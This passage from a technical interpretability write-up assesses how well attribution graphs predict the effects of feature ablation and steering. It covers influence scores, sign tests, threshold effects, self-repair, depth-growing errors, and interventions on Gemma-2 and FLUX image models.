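The layer range makes the 0.72 harder to interpret. Each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two, a choice that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. For targets in the next three layers, this blocks every path through another feature, so the measured effect includes only the direct edge, while the influence score also counts indirect paths. For targets in later layers, the ablation doesn't remove what the source writes after the range ends. The measurement method therefore causes some of the disagreement, and some of the agreement comes from direct edges that were almost certain to match, so I wouldn't treat 0.72 as a measure of how well influence predicts indirect effects.

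### Influence against other rankings

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) compares influence with other ways of choosing features to patch. Friedman and Song edit the weights of Gemma-2-2B to change one fact, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and build attribution graphs before and after the edit. Their method selects features that appear or disappear, and ranks them mainly by how much their influence on the answer changed. They then patch the selected features in the unedited model to suppress the old answer or promote the new one.

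The paper patches the top 5% of features at once and compares its selection with the same number of features chosen by influence over the whole graph. The effects below are changes in the answer's logit relative to the average logit, measured over 24 edits. The filter removes features whose activations changed no more than they did on control prompts about unedited facts.

| Goal | Features that changed | Features with the most influence |
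|---|---|---|
| Suppress the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppress the old answer, with filter | −24.8 | −35.3 |
| Promote the new answer | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Promote the new answer, with filter | 8.16 | 4.94 |

It is hard to do better than influence at finding features that support an answer the model already gives. Influence is worse at finding features that will produce a different answer, probably because many influential features, such as those for being about to name a city, support both answers. Editing the prompts also lowers their replacement score by about 0.3, so the influence scores for the new answer come from a less complete graph.

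Single features rarely moved the logit, since several features usually share one concept. In a smaller comparison over eight edits, the influence ranking still gave better single features than the Circuit-Diff ranking in most conditions, while ranking by activation did no better than chance. Activation also did poorly on the 20 prompts. However, Friedman and Song tried several steering strengths and end layers and report the best result for each set, so their figures are the largest effects each ranking could produce. These may be much larger than the effects of setting the same features to zero.

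Hanna and Ameisen check influence differently, by comparing it across prompts. For prompts where the model had to choose "a" or "an", they calculated how much of the influence between input and output passes through features for the planned word, such as "accountant". When the right article was "an", this share tended to be higher if the model chose correctly. When the right article was "a", the pattern was weaker and reversed, although the number of planning features was about the same.

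Ablation gave a matching result, as setting the planning features to zero hurt the models only on prompts that called for "an". This makes sense if "a" is the default, because a model can fall back on it without knowing the next word. Zeroing random features also hurt performance occasionally, so the damage alone is modest evidence. It is stronger evidence that multiplying the planning features by five improved performance, because multiplying random features did not help.

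### Testing the predicted direction

The correlations on the 20 prompts can't show whether the graph gets the signs of effects right. Influence, KL divergence and absolute ablation effects are all unsigned, so a graph with every sign reversed would have the same correlations. Testing signs requires comparing the signed total effect with the signed change in a logit or activation.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tests the signs of single edges by adding a unit vector along a source feature's decoder direction at every token of one turn in a conversation, then measuring the change in the target's preactivation. Across 300 conversations, the direction of the change matched the sign of the edge almost 100% of the time, and at least 95% in every graph. These graphs use sparse autoencoders, and their edges are approximations, so this agreement was less predictable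 in advance than it would be for transcoder edges. But the test covers only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. Signs are probably less reliable for weak edges and for total effects in which positive and negative paths nearly cancel.

Arithmetic allows more specific predictions. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and in its graph one set of paths carries the last digit while others carry the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their usual values. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the answer became 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but predicted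 the new digit less reliably.

### Features that switch on or off

The signed total effect assumes that the same features stay active. Suppose $q$ in the four-node example uses a JumpReLU and fires only if its preactivation is at least 1.5. Ablating $p$ lowers that preactivation from 3 to 1, which switches $q$ off. The logit loses all 6 units that $q$ contributed and gains 2 because $p$'s negative edge is gone, so it falls by 4 rather than the 2 predicted by the signed total effect.

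The error gets worse if we push $p$ below zero, as steering experiments often do.

| Multiple of $p$'s normal activation | Logit predicted by the signed total effect | Logit with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 |
| −4 | −5 | 9 |

The linear prediction is exact while $q$ stays on. Once $q$ is off, its activation can't fall any further, so $p$ affects the logit only through its direct edge. That edge is negative, so making $p$'s activation negative raises the logit. At −4 times its normal activation, $p$ appears to oppose the output, although ablating it shows that the output depends on it.

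Ablating a feature can also activate others that it had kept inactive, and neither the influence score nor the signed total effect accounts for them.

### Compensation by other components

When we remove one component of a model, others sometimes make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023, when they found that removing one attention layer of a language model could cause another layer to compensate. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of the most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, these layers may lower its probability by less, which partly offsets the ablation's effect.

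An attribution graph includes some of this compensation. If the ablated feature was an input to an active feature that suppresses the answer, the signed total effect includes the recovery as a negative path. But the graph omits compensation by silent features. Suppose a silent feature $r$ has a preactivation of −1, which includes −2 from $p$, and would add 1 to the logit per unit of activation. In the original example, without the threshold on $q$, ablating $p$ raises $r$'s activation to 1, which adds 1 to the logit. The logit therefore falls by 1 instead of the predicted 2.

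Normalization can also compensate. Removing a large vector from the residual stream usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains gets larger.

Ameisen and colleagues ran their feature-to-feature test partly to see how often self-repair weakens an effect. Self-repair should produce pairs with high influence but little ablation effect, and the three published plots contain few such pairs. But the experiments froze attention patterns, so no head could compensate by attending to a different token. Self-repair could be more common when attention patterns are free to change.

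### Errors that grow with depth

An ablation tests one feature at a time. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same change to it and to the original model. They changed the residual stream at a single token position by moving it along a feature's encoder vector, moving it in a random direction, or perturbing an earlier feature. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones in both models and compared the two differences. They allowed previously inactive features to activate in the replacement model, but kept attention patterns fixed in both models.

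One layer after the change, the replacement model's response and the true one had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 2 − (2 × 0.8) = 0.4 times their squared length, so the replacement model's response is typically about the right size but points roughly 37 degrees away from the true one. Across layers and types of perturbation, the cosine at this stage ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 for the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model.

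Both measures get worse with depth. The direction of the response drifts gradually, but its size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalization factors cause this. In the real model, a growing disturbance also increases the number the model divides by, which limits further growth. The local replacement model keeps that number fixed, so the disturbance isn't limited in this way.

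Cross-layer transcoders don't solve the problem. Their cosine similarities were broadly similar to those of per-layer transcoders, and their squared error after one layer was higher, although errors built up slightly faster over several layers in the largest per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer transcoders with the most features showed signs of being slightly less faithful than those with fewer.

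A transcoder can also reproduce a model's outputs by a different mechanism, and then the two may respond differently to a change. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread demonstrates this with a toy model that computes absolute values. Two ReLU neurons can compute $|x|$ exactly, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, but a transcoder trained to imitate them may learn another solution. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model of Boolean logic, whose true circuit is known, to show that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of single steps that gives the same outputs. Common sparsity penalties encourage this replacement. The difference would show up in interventions on the intermediate steps, but not in the final output on ordinary inputs.

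Interventions worked as expected in many case studies, but those studies used a less demanding test than the one behind these results. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole supernode and check only whether other supernodes and the output move in the expected direction. They also try several end layers and report the one with the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse. They conclude that the graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

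### What large steering factors show

Many interventions multiply feature activations by large or negative factors, because setting them to zero often changes too little. Hanna and colleagues did this in Gemma-2 (2B), which correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a group of Texas features in the graph for this prompt and a group of California features in the graph for the same question about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they set the Texas features to −4 times and the California features to 10 times their original values, using constrained patching in layers 16–21.

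| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Below 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | Below 0.036 | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |

The probability of "not" stayed the same and that of "the" barely moved, so the intervention had a quite specific effect rather than simply disrupting the model. It also produced the capital of California, although the researchers changed only features for the states. Later layers must be able to use these features to choose a capital, as the graph suggests.

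It doesn't follow that the Texas features are necessary for the answer at their normal strength. The logit for "Austin" fell by $\ln(0.441/0.087) = 1.6$ relative to the logit for "not". Moving a feature from its normal activation to −4 times that value changes it five times as much as ablation does. If the Texas features caused the whole fall and the response was linear, setting them to zero would have lowered the logit by only about 0.3, leaving "Austin" with a probability of about 36%, far ahead of any other token. But the table for feature $p$ shows how wrong a linear estimate can be, so the only way to find out is to run the ablation.

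Negative factors also create states that the model's own computation may never produce. A transcoder feature can't have a negative activation, but a factor of −4 not only turns off Texas but also adds the opposite of the Texas direction to the residual stream. Later components may respond to that in ways unrelated to their normal role.

Ameisen and colleagues think that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, so an intervention may need a large factor even when the graph describes the mechanism correctly. In the Dallas experiment, whatever the Texas features write outside layers 16–21 stays in place, and so does any information about Texas in error nodes or in features that the researchers didn't include. The size of the group also matters. In the acronym example, the supernode that promotes an "A" contains only one feature, compared with six in the corresponding group for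 "D", and acts mostly through another supernode. Reversing it at −1 has only a minor effect on the logit, while −5 has a clear one.

A smaller factor was enough to change the model's language. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which it normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set its Spanish features to −2 times their usual values throughout, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The topic stayed the same, which supports the graph's separate paths for language and topic. This is one sampled continuation, so we can't tell from it how often the intervention works.

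### Interventions on image models

Mazur and colleagues use even larger factors, from −15 to −80, on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], but test these on many images. Annotators compared pairs of images without knowing which intervention had produced them. The graphs cover only the earlier part of the network, so an effect on the finished image must also pass through many later layers.

One experiment tested whether attribution predicts when an intervention will work. The model generates an image in four steps, and the share of absolute attribution from the text side of the network falls from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last, so text features for a cat should matter early and have almost no effect later. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

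Another experiment concerns negative edges. The graph for a cat feature contains a text feature that fires on the word "dog" and has many negative edges, which suggests that the text feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. The researchers tested this on 36 images generated from dog prompts.

| Intervention | Images in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|
| Suppressor at −60 | 0% |
| Dog features at −60 | 2.8% |
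| Dog features at −20 and suppressor at −30 | 36.1% |

The result fits the graph, since a cat should appear only if we both weaken the dog features and remove the cat's suppressor. But Mazur and colleagues point out that the combined intervention also uses a smaller factor on the dog features than the intervention on those features alone. To isolate the suppressor's contribution, we would need to test the dog features at −20 with the suppressor unchanged.

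The fairest test of the graph compares it with simpler ways to choose features. The model tends to draw objects in their usual colours, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red and three others at −80 each time, and changed only how they chose those three. They used eight prompts with 30 images each.

| Choice of the three other features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
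|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Selecting features with the graph clearly worked better than selecting them by activation on the prompt, in line with the results for language models. It was also better than co-activation at producing the right colour, though not by a statistically significant margin, and it destroyed the object less often. But on one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", it destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images. The features that make a strawberry red also seem to help make it recognisable as a strawberry, and the graph for the red feature covers only their effect on colour.
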